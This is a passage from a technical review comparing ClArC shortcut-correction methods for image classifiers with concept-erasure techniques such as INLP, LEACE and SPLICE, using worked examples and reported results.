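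For the hidden message in VGG-16, RR-ClArC narrowed the gap between accuracy on clean and biased images from 41.3 to 17.3 points, and 22.1 points of this 24-point reduction came from higher accuracy on biased images. In EfficientNet-B0, it narrowed the gap from 21.3 to 3.1 points, but 5.5 points of the reduction came from lower accuracy on clean images.

Some of RR-ClArC's leads are too small to show that it is better. For the collar in ResNet-18, it reached 75.3% and RRR 74.7%, each with a standard error of 2.8 points. For brightness in VGG-16, it led P-ClArC by only 0.3 points. The standard errors reported for Bone Age and ISIC 2019 are about what the test set sizes alone would produce, so they probably don't include variation between training runs. For the hidden message in VGG-16, however, RR-ClArC led P-ClArC and A-ClArC by more than seven points, with standard errors of about one point,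 which is hard to attribute to chance in the test images.

P-ClArC did the most harm in EfficientNet-B0, where correcting for the hidden message lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 19.7% and biased accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%. *Reactive Model Correction* later found that artifact directions in an EfficientNet-B0 overlapped strongly with the average directions of whole classes, so the projection may have removed much of what the network used to tell lesions apart. In *Reveal to Revise*, however, P-ClArC had almost no effect on the same type of network. That study used classifier CAVs and chose the layer for each correction on validation data, whereas Dreyer and colleagues always used a signal-CAV from the last convolutional layer. Either of these differences, or the different artifacts, could explain the contrast.

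### Which results carry over

All three studies come from the same research group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Still, RR-ClArC consistently outperformed P-ClArC on images in convolutional networks. Across the 2024 and 2025 studies, RR-ClArC had higher accuracy on biased images in 17 of 18 cases and tied in the other. But neither method worked on the vision transformer.

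The harm from P-ClArC is common but hard to predict. In eight of the 33 image tests across the three studies, it lowered accuracy on clean or ordinary test images by more than ten points. Knowing only the network or only the artifact isn't enough to predict such a drop. Projecting out the collar direction severely reduced clean accuracy in VGG-16 but barely changed it in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, while projecting out the hidden message direction barely changed it in VGG-16 and severely reduced it in the other two. An analyst therefore has to test P-ClArC on clean images for each combination of network and artifact, or use R-ClArC, which lowered accuracy by at most one point in the 2025 study.

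RRR's rank varies the most of any method. It fails on brightness because it needs a mask, but its results also vary for artifacts with a clear location. In VGG-16, it recovered 97% of the gap for timestamps in HyperKvasir but only 24% for those in ImageNet. The two tests differ in the number of classes, the share of affected images and the range of penalties, so comparing them doesn't establish why the results differ.

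Little of the evidence comes from natural artifacts. Only the band-aids, lead letters and collars in these head-to-head tests occurred in the original data, and the pasted band-aids barely affected accuracy to begin with. Collars are the hardest natural case. RR-ClArC recovered 90% of a fairly small gap in VGG-16, but only about half of a 38-point gap in the other two networks, which still misclassified almost a quarter of the photographs with collars. The figures above 90% for inserted artifacts may therefore overstate what a hospital could expect.

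### Comparisons outside the original group

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, which proposes a rival method, tested two ClArC variants on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Unlike in the tests above, the artifact was an irrelevant pattern that pointed to the right class, so the uncorrected network was more accurate on images that contained it. A-ClArC reduced the network's reliance on the artifact but lowered accuracy on images both with and without it. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the reliance only marginally and widened the accuracy gap between the two sets. A correction should lower accuracy somewhat on images with a helpful artifact, but the loss on images without it is an unwanted side effect.

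Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with two established methods that do not use explanations. Both established methods divide the training data into *groups* by class and artifact. Skin lesions, for example, could form four groups: moles with and without a band-aid, and melanomas with and without one.

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final linear layer, on a small set in which all groups are equally common.
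- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network to reduce the loss of the group on which it does worst, instead of the average loss.

The comparison also included Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023. CFKD generates slightly altered images that flip the network's decision and adds them to the training data to break the link between artifact and class.

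Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard by using little training data, a very strong correlation between artifact and class, and validation data with the same correlation. They tested synthetic and real images, and built two versions of each dataset, one with the artifact distributed symmetrically across the classes and one without this symmetry. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

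The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and group DRO, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. This is encouraging for ClArC, but the study doesn't include A-ClArC or R-ClArC, and Bender helped to develop CFKD. Both researchers also work at TU Berlin, where part of the ClArC research took place. To treat all methods alike, they applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers typically use it from the start of training.

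Small groups are a particular problem for DFR. If the training set has only five melanomas with band-aids, a set with equal numbers from each group can contain at most five images per group without repeats. ClArC can estimate the band-aid direction using only moles with and without band-aids, so it doesn't need melanomas with band-aids for this step.

The method may still need samples from the rare group later, to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. Delzer and Bender found that having too few of these samples in the validation data made such choices unreliable for the methods they tested. Labeling was also difficult because SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups. The researchers in the Berlin studies could insert most of the artifacts themselves, so they had exact labels and as many test images with the artifact as they wanted. An analyst with a natural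 artifact and only a few counterexamples may not find the settings that produced the best results in the tables.

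## How ClArC differs from concept erasure

P-ClArC resembles *concept erasure*, a family of methods developed mainly in language research. These methods change a model's representations so that a classifier can no longer predict a certain concept, often a person's gender, from them. For instance, a program that screens job applications should not consider gender, even when an applicant's text reveals it.

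Most erasure methods try to prevent only linear classifiers from detecting a concept. A representation has *linear guardedness* for a concept if no linear predictor can use it to predict the concept better than a constant guess. If 30% of images show a band-aid, the best constant guess gives every image a 30% chance of showing one. Under linear guardedness, no weighted sum of the activations improves on that guess.

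### From repeated projections to a single formula

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which works in rounds.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project out the classifier's weight vector, which makes this classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common label.

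One round of INLP makes the same projection as P-ClArC with a classifier CAV, except that P-ClArC also adds a constant. INLP needs more rounds because several directions can each reveal part of the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with a male bias from words with a female bias. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network reached 85.0% because the embeddings still contained information about the bias that linear classifiers couldn't use.

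Linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE, 2022) looks for a single projection instead. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as an adversarial game. Training adjusts a linear predictor to recover the concept and a limited-rank projection to prevent this.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that erasure needs neither rounds nor a game. They proved that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its covariance with the concept is zero. For a concept that is either present ($t=1$) or absent ($t=0$), the covariance is

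$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, t) = p(1-p)\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the share of samples with the concept and $\delta$ is their mean activation minus the mean of the other samples. Linear guardedness therefore requires the two groups to have the same mean.

Equal means are enough because a linear predictor's average output for a group is its output at the group's mean activation. With a convex loss, such as the one logistic regression uses, spreading the outputs around this average cannot reduce the expected loss. So if both groups have the same mean, the predictor can do no better than a constant guess. If the means differ, a small weight along $\delta$ improves on the best constant guess.

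A linear map $x \mapsto Px + b$ thus guards the concept if and only if $P\delta = 0$. Many maps satisfy this, and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a single concept, and with an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

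where $\mu$ is the mean of all activations. LEACE first rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. It then projects out the concept and reverses the rescaling.

The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ has the same direction as the weights of a linear regression that predicts the concept. LEACE uses this direction, which is that of a classifier CAV, to estimate how much of the concept a sample contains. It then moves the sample along the difference of means, which is the direction of a signal-CAV.

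The earlier two-neuron example shows the benefit. Its activations are $(s+d,\ d)$, where $s$ is an artifact and $d$ is an unrelated feature, and the rest of the network adds them. Suppose half of the images have the artifact, $d$ averages zero, and $s$ and $d$ are independent.

| Method | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $(s+d,\ d)$ | $s+2d$ |
| INLP, one round, or P-ClArC with a classifier CAV | $(d+s/2,\ d+s/2)$ | $s+2d$ |
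| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | $0$ |
| P-ClArC with the signal-CAV | $(0,\ d)$ | $d$ |
| LEACE | $(d+0.5,\ d)$ | $2d+0.5$ |

One round of INLP leaves the output as dependent on the artifact as before, and two rounds erase all the information in the activations. P-ClArC with the signal-CAV removes the artifact but also halves the response to $d$, which may be useful. LEACE keeps all of that response because it can use the second neuron to work out how much of the first neuron's activation comes from $d$. Real activations are noisier, so the artifact and $d$ would not separate as cleanly. LEACE also leaves every image with the average amount of the artifact, whereas P-ClArC gives every image the clean value.

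Tests on language models suggest that the size of the change matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from single layers of BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some linear information, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

They also erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. For a concept with two values, SAL removes the same direction as P-ClArC with the signal-CAV. But SAL also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the angle of the projection may not explain the whole difference in error.

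### How close P-ClArC comes to linear guardedness

A short derivation, not a published result, connects P-ClArC with the LEACE theorem. P-ClArC multiplies every sample's activations by $I - vv^\top$ and adds the same constant. The constant shifts both groups equally, so the difference between their means becomes $(I - vv^\top)\delta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $\delta$, the squared length of this difference is

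$$\lVert (I-vv^\top)\delta \rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 - (v^\top\delta)^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta.$$

P-ClArC therefore achieves linear guardedness only if $v$ is parallel to $\delta$. A signal-CAV is parallel to $\delta$ on the data used to compute it, because it is the difference of means. For other CAVs, 44% of the difference remains when the cosine between $v$ and $\delta$ is 0.9, and 80% remains when it is 0.6.

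Erasure researchers arrived at the same projection independently. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call it Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They found that applying it once removed gender information from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

How easy the artifact is to detect depends on how much $d$ varies as well as on the length of the remaining difference. After one round of INLP in the two-neuron example, 71% of the difference remains. A linear classifier can still identify every image with the artifact if $d$ hardly varies, but the remaining difference is hard to notice in a single image when $d$ varies a lot.

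Even a perfect fit guarantees guardedness only on the data used for fitting. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a strong concept, the squared difference remaining on new data grows with the number of activations and shrinks with the number of fitting samples. So if an analyst has found only a few dozen band-aids, a signal-CAV from a layer with hundreds of activations will probably leave part of the difference in new images.

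### Removing information and reducing its use

Concept erasure is based on the argument that a model cannot use a concept that is absent from its representations. It removes information about the concept whether or not the model uses it, and a developer can apply it without knowing what the model will do next. ClArC starts from evidence that a particular model uses an artifact and is meant to reduce that use.

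The difference is clearest in A-ClArC and RR-ClArC. Their frozen layers contain as much information about the band-aid after the correction as before, so a linear classifier could detect it just as well. Both methods would therefore fail completely by the standard of linear guardedness, even if the diagnosis no longer depended on the band-aid.

Conversely, a later layer can recover an artifact that is linearly guarded. Suppose an activation is $-1$ or $1$, equally often, in images with the artifact and always 0 in the others. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the artifact is linearly guarded. But if the next layer computes the activation's absolute value, the result is 1 with the artifact and 0 without it.

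This is one reason to erase a concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the changed activations to the next layer, fit LEACE there, and repeat this through the last layer. Fitting each layer on the original network might leave some of the concept in place, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. ClArC normally corrects the network at a single layer.

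In a network whose head is a single linear layer, the two approaches largely coincide. Erasing with $P$ and then applying the output weights $w$ gives $w^\top P x$, which is the same as applying the weights $w' = P^\top w$ to the original activations. These weights satisfy

$$w'^\top \delta = w^\top P\delta = 0.$$

RR-ClArC with the signal-CAV penalises this same product. All the methods that remove $\delta$ therefore produce weights orthogonal to it, but the weights differ. P-ClArC gives the ones closest to the original weights, LEACE gives those that change the outputs least on the data, and RR-ClArC with a very strong penalty gives those that fit the training labels best.

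Retraining can eliminate even this difference. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions after a linear classifier is retrained on the projected data. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and no penalty on the weights. Under these conditions, P-ClArC with the signal-CAV would make the same predictions as LEACE after the last layer is retrained. The choice between them matters when the head stays frozen, contains several nonlinear layers or is trained with a penalty on its weights. ClArC is often used under such conditions, for example in VGG-16.

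The methods also differ in the labels they need and in what they guarantee.

| Method | Labels needed | What changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Concept | Activations | Linear classifiers fail on the fitting data if the rounds run to completion |
| LEACE | Concept | Activations, in one layer or all | Linear guardedness on the fitting data |
| P-ClArC | Artifact | Activations in one layer | The output ignores movement along $v$ |
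| A-ClArC | Artifact and task | Weights after one layer | None |
| RR-ClArC | Artifact and task | Weights after one layer | The output ignores movement along $v$ if the head is linear and the penalty reaches zero |

P-ClArC's guarantee holds for any head. LEACE gives the same guarantee for movement along $\delta$, because $P\delta = 0$. The artifact may also move the activations in other directions, which neither guarantee covers.

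### When the concept goes with the class

The correlation between artifact and class that creates a shortcut also makes erasure risky. A classifier that predicts band-aids may learn to recognise moles too, so projecting out its weights also removes information about the diagnosis.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the classifier does not need to use the diagnosis. They assume that separate activations represent the task and the concept, and that the concept's own activations predict it perfectly. Their classifier, like an SVM, separates the groups by the widest possible gap.

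Suppose the closest images on either side of the boundary have activations $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, where the first number represents the task and the second the concept. A classifier that uses only the concept has a gap of 2. One that gives both activations equal weight has a gap of $2\sqrt 2 \approx 2.8$, so training selects it. Projecting out this classifier's direction changes a sample's task activation from $x_1$ to $(x_1 - x_2)/2$. An image with activations $(1, 3)$ then has a task activation of $-1$, which has the wrong sign. A model that did not use the concept before the projection would now depend on it.

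Their experiments on text classifiers and synthetic data confirm the problem. When they applied INLP to a classifier that did not use the concept, it either began to use it or became less accurate. The stronger the correlation between concept and task, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing at random. Adversarial training, which trains the representation to keep a classifier from detecting the concept, did not remove all of the concept either, and on most datasets it left about as much as ordinary training did. Anders and colleagues describe a related method for images, in which an added network detects the artifact and the original network learns to share as little information with it as possible.

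This criticism applies to P-ClArC with an SVM's CAV too, though P-ClArC makes only one projection and so cannot destroy as much as dozens of rounds. The signal-CAV does not depend on the width of a gap, but it can also include the diagnosis. Take 50 melanomas without band-aids and 50 moles, half of which have one. The first activation is 1 for a mole and 0 for a melanoma, and the second is 1 if there is a band-aid and 0 otherwise. The images with a band-aid have a mean of $(1, 1)$ and the others have a mean of $(1/3, 0)$, so

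$$\delta = (2/3,\ 1).$$

The first entry is there only because all the band-aids are beside moles. Any linear method that guards the band-aid must remove $\delta$, which leaves only the value of $3x_1 - 2x_2$.

| Image | Activations | $3x_1 - 2x_2$ |
|---|---|---:|
| Melanoma, no band-aid | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Mole, no band-aid | $(1, 0)$ | 3 |
| Mole with band-aid | $(1, 1)$ | 1 |
| Melanoma with band-aid (not in the data) | $(0, 1)$ | −2 |

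The average is 1 both with and without a band-aid, as linear guardedness requires. But erasure has reversed the shortcut instead of making the model ignore the band-aid, which now counts *against* a mole.

The signal-CAV computed from moles alone is the direction $(0, 1)$. Projecting it out leaves $x_1$, which gives the right diagnosis for all four kinds of image. The activations are still not linearly guarded, because moles are more likely than melanomas to have had a band-aid, so the diagnosis carries some information about the band-aid. This doesn't matter for correcting a shortcut, because the model's diagnosis no longer depends on the band-aid.

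He and colleagues prove more generally that if the task and the concept are associated, a representation that is linearly guarded both across the whole dataset and within each class cannot keep any linear information about the task.

They also tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to erase was the chest tube doctors use to treat it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 showed a pneumothorax. The researchers wanted to protect patients' treatment history, not to correct a shortcut, but other studies have found that pneumothorax classifiers do use chest tubes as a shortcut.

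The AUC measures how well classifiers detected each feature in the activations of RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The results for tubes come from comparing images with the same diagnosis.

| Activations | Pneumothorax, linear classifier | Chest tube, within a diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| After task-conditional LEACE | 0.865 | 0.767 |

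LEACE made the linear classifier much worse and still left the tubes detectable. After erasure, the classifier was worse at recognising treated pneumothoraces than untreated ones, as expected from the band-aid example. A small neural network's score fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the task information was still present in nonlinear form.

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which removes the difference between images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis. It avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss and protected the tubes about equally well. Computing a CAV within a single class uses the same idea. But task-conditional LEACE needs examples of every combination of class and concept, and only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax. For band-aids that never occur beside melanomas, one combination would have no examples.

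The advantage also depends on a strong association between the attributes. In face photographs from CelebA, task-conditional LEACE helped mainly with the most strongly associated pairs. Its average benefit across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

An earlier result from *LEACE* fits the same explanation. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Within a profession, the gap between the shares of men and women classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations. Linear guardedness across the whole dataset does not control differences within a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2020 and, in their fairness experiments, trained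 each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

### Erasing less of the task

Joint subspace estimation (JSE) is meant to separate the artifact from the task before removing anything. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) train two logistic regressions on the same activations, one for the artifact and one for the task, and require their weight vectors to be perpendicular. They repeat this to find further directions for each. JSE removes a direction only if that direction predicts the artifact better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the task.

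JSE was tested on image models trained on birds photographed over land or water, and on faces in which hair colour was correlated with sex. After the concept of background or sex was removed from the models' representations, JSE gave better results than INLP, R-LACE and LEACE on images without the correlation, especially when the correlation in training had been strong. On a text dataset, JSE only matched the best of the other methods, possibly because the two concepts overlapped in the model's representations.

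Another test used a BERT model fine-tuned on data without the artifact, a pair of exclamation marks. The model should not have learned to rely on the exclamation marks, so removing them should not have reduced its accuracy. JSE was the only method that caused no loss of accuracy. With the other methods, the loss grew with the correlation in the data used to fit the projection.

Like the method for separating entangled CAVs, JSE assumes that concept directions are at right angles. Holstege and colleagues defend this assumption with a similar argument, that large representations have enough dimensions for it to hold. JSE also gives up linear guardedness. In their 2025 paper, Holstege and colleagues write that several methods that try to preserve task information, including R-ClArC, do the same.

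The 2025 paper proposes SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, to spare the task *without* giving up guardedness. It adds a second condition to the one in LEACE. If $c_y$ is the covariance between the activations and the task label, the projection must satisfy

$$P\delta = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P c_y = c_y.$$

Among the projections that do so, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. Such a projection exists unless $\delta$ and $c_y$ are parallel, in which case it would have to both remove and preserve the same direction.

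In the band-aid example, the means of moles and melanomas differ by $(1, 0.5)$. An orthogonal projection that removes $\delta$ shrinks the difference in the first activation from 1 to 0.46, while SPLICE keeps it at 1. A frozen head that uses the first activation would therefore receive the full average difference. But SPLICE also removes $\delta$, so all remaining information is again a multiple of $3x_1 - 2x_2$, and a band-aid is still evidence against a mole. He et al. prove more generally that preserving the covariance with the task does not resolve the conflict.

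Tests on language models show both the benefit and a side effect. Holstege and colleagues measured how strongly Llama models relied on stereotypes and on factual gender when choosing between "he" and "she". For example, "plumber" is only stereotypically male, while "waitress" is factually female. Each number in the table is the factor by which the odds of "he" change when the stereotype or factual-gender score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

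| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual gender | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the effect of factual gender. In Llama 2 7B, however, that effect became much stronger than in the original model, so preserving a covariance does not always preserve the model's behaviour. SPLICE can also distort the activations more than LEACE, and it sometimes failed in middle layers. This could be a problem in image models, where the best layer for correcting an artifact is often not the last one.

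These experiments compared JSE and SPLICE mainly with other erasure methods, not with ClArC, so they do not show whether erasure or ClArC would correct a shortcut better on the same data. A fair test would have to compare accuracy on clean and biased images. Measuring only linear guardedness would put A-ClArC and RR-ClArC at a disadvantage, because they are not designed to achieve it.

SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024 for language models, lies between the two approaches. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. The method identifies the features that influence a classifier's output, a person decides which of them are irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT sets those to zero. Like erasure, it removes information from the activations, but like ClArC, it starts from what the model uses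 and relies on a person's judgement. It doesn't need labelled examples of the artifact, but the autoencoder must represent the artifact separately from the features the task requires.

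## How completely the reliance is removed

A developer who says that a correction has removed a model's reliance on an artifact could mean any of four things:

1. The output no longer changes when the activations move along the artifact direction.
2. Predictions no longer change when somebody adds the artifact itself to an image.
3. The model no longer uses any other trace of the artifact.
4. The model doesn't use any other shortcut either.

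P-ClArC guarantees the first claim for the direction it projects out, and tests on poisoned images address the second. A hospital would want something close to the fourth, but none of the first three claims guarantees the next.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a network adds up points for "mole". Apart from the lesion, the colour of a band-aid adds 2 points, its outline 1, and the shadow under its edge 1. A ruler, a separate artifact, adds 1. The analyst's CAV represents only the colour. A tester who pastes a cut-out band-aid onto an image adds the colour and the outline, but no shadow. The table shows how many points each test still adds after different corrections.

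| The corrected network ignores | Movement along the CAV | Pasted band-aid | Real band-aid | Ruler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour and outline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour, outline and shadow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first claim has held in practice without the second. In the vision transformer that Pahde and colleagues tested, RR-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity along the CAV to zero, but accuracy on images with the artifact hardly improved. The other claims also don't require the first. If a CAV captures both the band-aid and the look of the mole, a model that ignores band-aids completely should still respond to movement along that CAV.

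Counting changed predictions can also miss a remaining effect, because an artifact may raise a score without changing the predicted class. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs with eight inserted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely flipped a prediction, because the others still pointed to the same class. In three of five training runs, a test that counted flips detected no shortcuts. A test that measured the change in the score detected all eight.

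### What each measure can miss

Adding a CAV to the activations and then projecting it out is circular, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge, and their ISIC 2019 results show how little such a test proves. When they added the band-aid CAV to the input pixels, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.38. P-ClArC raised it to 0.83, recovering about three quarters of the drop. But adding the CAV made the network less likely to predict a mole, so the CAV did not meaningfully represent band-aids at this layer, and P-ClArC had mostly undone a disturbance that had little to do with the shortcut.

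TCAV is the share of images in which the output rises along the CAV, so it ignores the size of the effect. Suppose the slope is 5 in half of the images and −5 in the other half, perhaps because band-aids make the network more confident about small moles and less confident about large ones. TCAV is then 0.5, the score of a concept with no consistent influence, although moving along the CAV strongly changes the output for every image. If the slope were instead 0.001 in every image, TCAV would be 1 despite the negligible effect. The average squared slope distinguishes these two cases, but it still measures only the effect of small movements around the tested images.

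Relevance maps can overstate or understate a model's reliance on an artifact. In *Reveal to Revise*, A-ClArC restored most of EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with inserted text, but the relevance on the text rose slightly. This may be because a map divides up the score of a single class, whereas the prediction depends on the differences between class scores. If the text adds 3 points to every class's score, it receives relevance but cannot change the prediction. A-ClArC's loss does not discourage such a contribution.

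The opposite error, where a map looks clean but the network still relies on the shortcut, is more dangerous. Someone can manipulate a network's maps without changing its predictions. An improved map is especially weak evidence that the reliance is gone if the training penalised relevance on the artifact.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that relevance maps can miss sensitivity to size, position or colour profile, and cannot highlight the absence of a feature, so some shortcuts may never appear on them. One of the paper's tasks is to classify follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, in images of rat ovaries. Growing follicles are usually larger than those at the earliest stage, but they should be classified by the cells inside them. A map that highlights the follicle would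 look sensible whether the network used those cells or only the follicle's size.

Accuracy on poisoned images is closer to what a user cares about, but an inserted artifact can cover valid evidence. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore accept that even an ideal model may react when an artifact covers a relevant part of the image. A control could separate the effect of covering evidence from the effect of the artifact's appearance. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% with pasted band-aids, but only to 76% with skin-coloured patches of the same shape in the same places. Covering the lesion then accounts for about four of the ten points. A correction that raised accuracy on the band-aid images to 76% might have removed the whole effect of the band-aid's appearance.

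An accuracy gap between sets of different photographs is even harder to interpret. The CounterAnimals benchmark measures reliance on backgrounds by comparing accuracy on a "common" and a "counter" subset of animal photographs. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the images, a gap remained, so reliance on the background could not fully explain the original one. The shirt collars in CelebA pose a similar problem, because people photographed with collars may differ from those without in ways that make their hair colour harder to recognise.

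### How an artifact survives a correction

If the CAV is misaligned, the projection leaves part of the artifact in the activations. Even a CAV that perfectly matches the artifact's average effect can fail when the artifact takes several forms.

Suppose that clean images have the activations $(0,0)$. Half of the band-aids are red and change the activations to $(1,0)$, and the other half are blue and change them to $(0,1)$. The signal-CAV points along the average change, $(1,1)$. Projecting it out leaves

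$$(1,0) \to (0.5,\,-0.5), \qquad (0,1) \to (-0.5,\,0.5).$$

The average is now $(0,0)$ with or without a band-aid, so the band-aid is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor beats a constant guess under a convex loss such as that of logistic regression. But a simple threshold, $x_1 > 0.25$, would still pick out every red band-aid, and later layers can use the remaining information. Suppose the next layer computes $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$. Because this layer is not linear, half of the band-aid's effect survives the projection. The output for a band-aid of either colour falls from 1 to 0.5, while clean images still give 0.

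Separate CAVs for red and blue band-aids would solve this, but the analyst would have to know that the distinction matters. Each extra direction may also remove something useful. Real band-aids probably vary in more than two ways, which could help explain why the signal-CAV in *Reactive Model Correction* aligned poorly with the changes in individual images.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove these traces. If A-ClArC adds cut-out band-aids to every class, the colour and outline become less informative, but the shadow still appears only beside moles. The network can keep using the shadow, or learn to use it more. RR-ClArC has a similar weakness, because it penalises one direction, and any other trace of the artifact still helps the network fit the training labels.

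### When another shortcut remains

Many images contain more than one shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens when a method corrects only one of them. Each image shows a car against a background with another object beside it, and the network has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, urban cars usually appear with a city background and an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars with a rural background and an object such as a cow.

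The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25%, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy in each of the last three groups fell below the weighted average for all images. Many existing methods, including some designed to combat shortcuts, reduced one gap but widened another. The researchers compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

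Li and colleagues also studied a natural shortcut, the Chinese watermark in the ImageNet class "carton", which the ClArC team had already found with SpRAy. They added a similar watermark to every validation image. Accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points on average across the models they tested, and from 76.1% to 49.4% in a ResNet-50. Some larger models and models with more training data lost less accuracy, but none avoided the loss completely. The added watermark had different wording from those in the training images, so the models responded to more than one exact pattern, and a correction that works only for a watermark copied from the training data would not be enough.

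The Whac-A-Mole effect also appears in later work. Alavi repeated the UrbanCars test with Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to training images that a first model misclassified. The method closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut. Suppose the car's shape adds 2 points to the score for the correct class. The background adds 3 points if it matches and subtracts 3 if it misleads, and the object adds or subtracts 2.5 in the same way. The network is right if the total is positive.

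| Background | Object | Before correction | After removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Matches | Matches | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Misleads | Matches | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Matches | Misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Misleads | Misleads | −3.5 | −0.5 |

In the third group, the network was right before the correction and wrong after it, although the object counts for 2.5 points both before and after. The background had been offsetting the effect of the misleading object. The lowest score still improves, from −3.5 to −0.5.

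Alavi proves a general version of this result for a simplified linear model. If training randomises one shortcut, the weight of the other stays the same, and the worst group never becomes less accurate. An experiment with bird photographs, in which the shortcuts were the background (land or water) and a watermark, agreed with the prediction. The table shows accuracy in percent when training randomised neither, one or both shortcuts.

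| Randomised in training | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

These results need independent confirmation, because they come from a single-author preprint for which AI tools helped draft the proofs and run the experiments. The linear model also assumes that the two shortcuts are independent within each class. If they tend to occur together, or if training penalises large weights, removing one can increase the weight of the other.

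The risk also depends on the variant of ClArC. P-ClArC doesn't retrain the network, so with a linear head it can change a ruler's influence only if the ruler's direction overlaps with the band-aid's. But it may still remove the influence of a band-aid that offset a misleading ruler in the same image. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC continue training on images in which rulers still help predict the class, so the network may learn to rely on rulers more. The three successive corrections in *Reveal to Revise* don't show whether the variants differ in this way, because they all used RRR.

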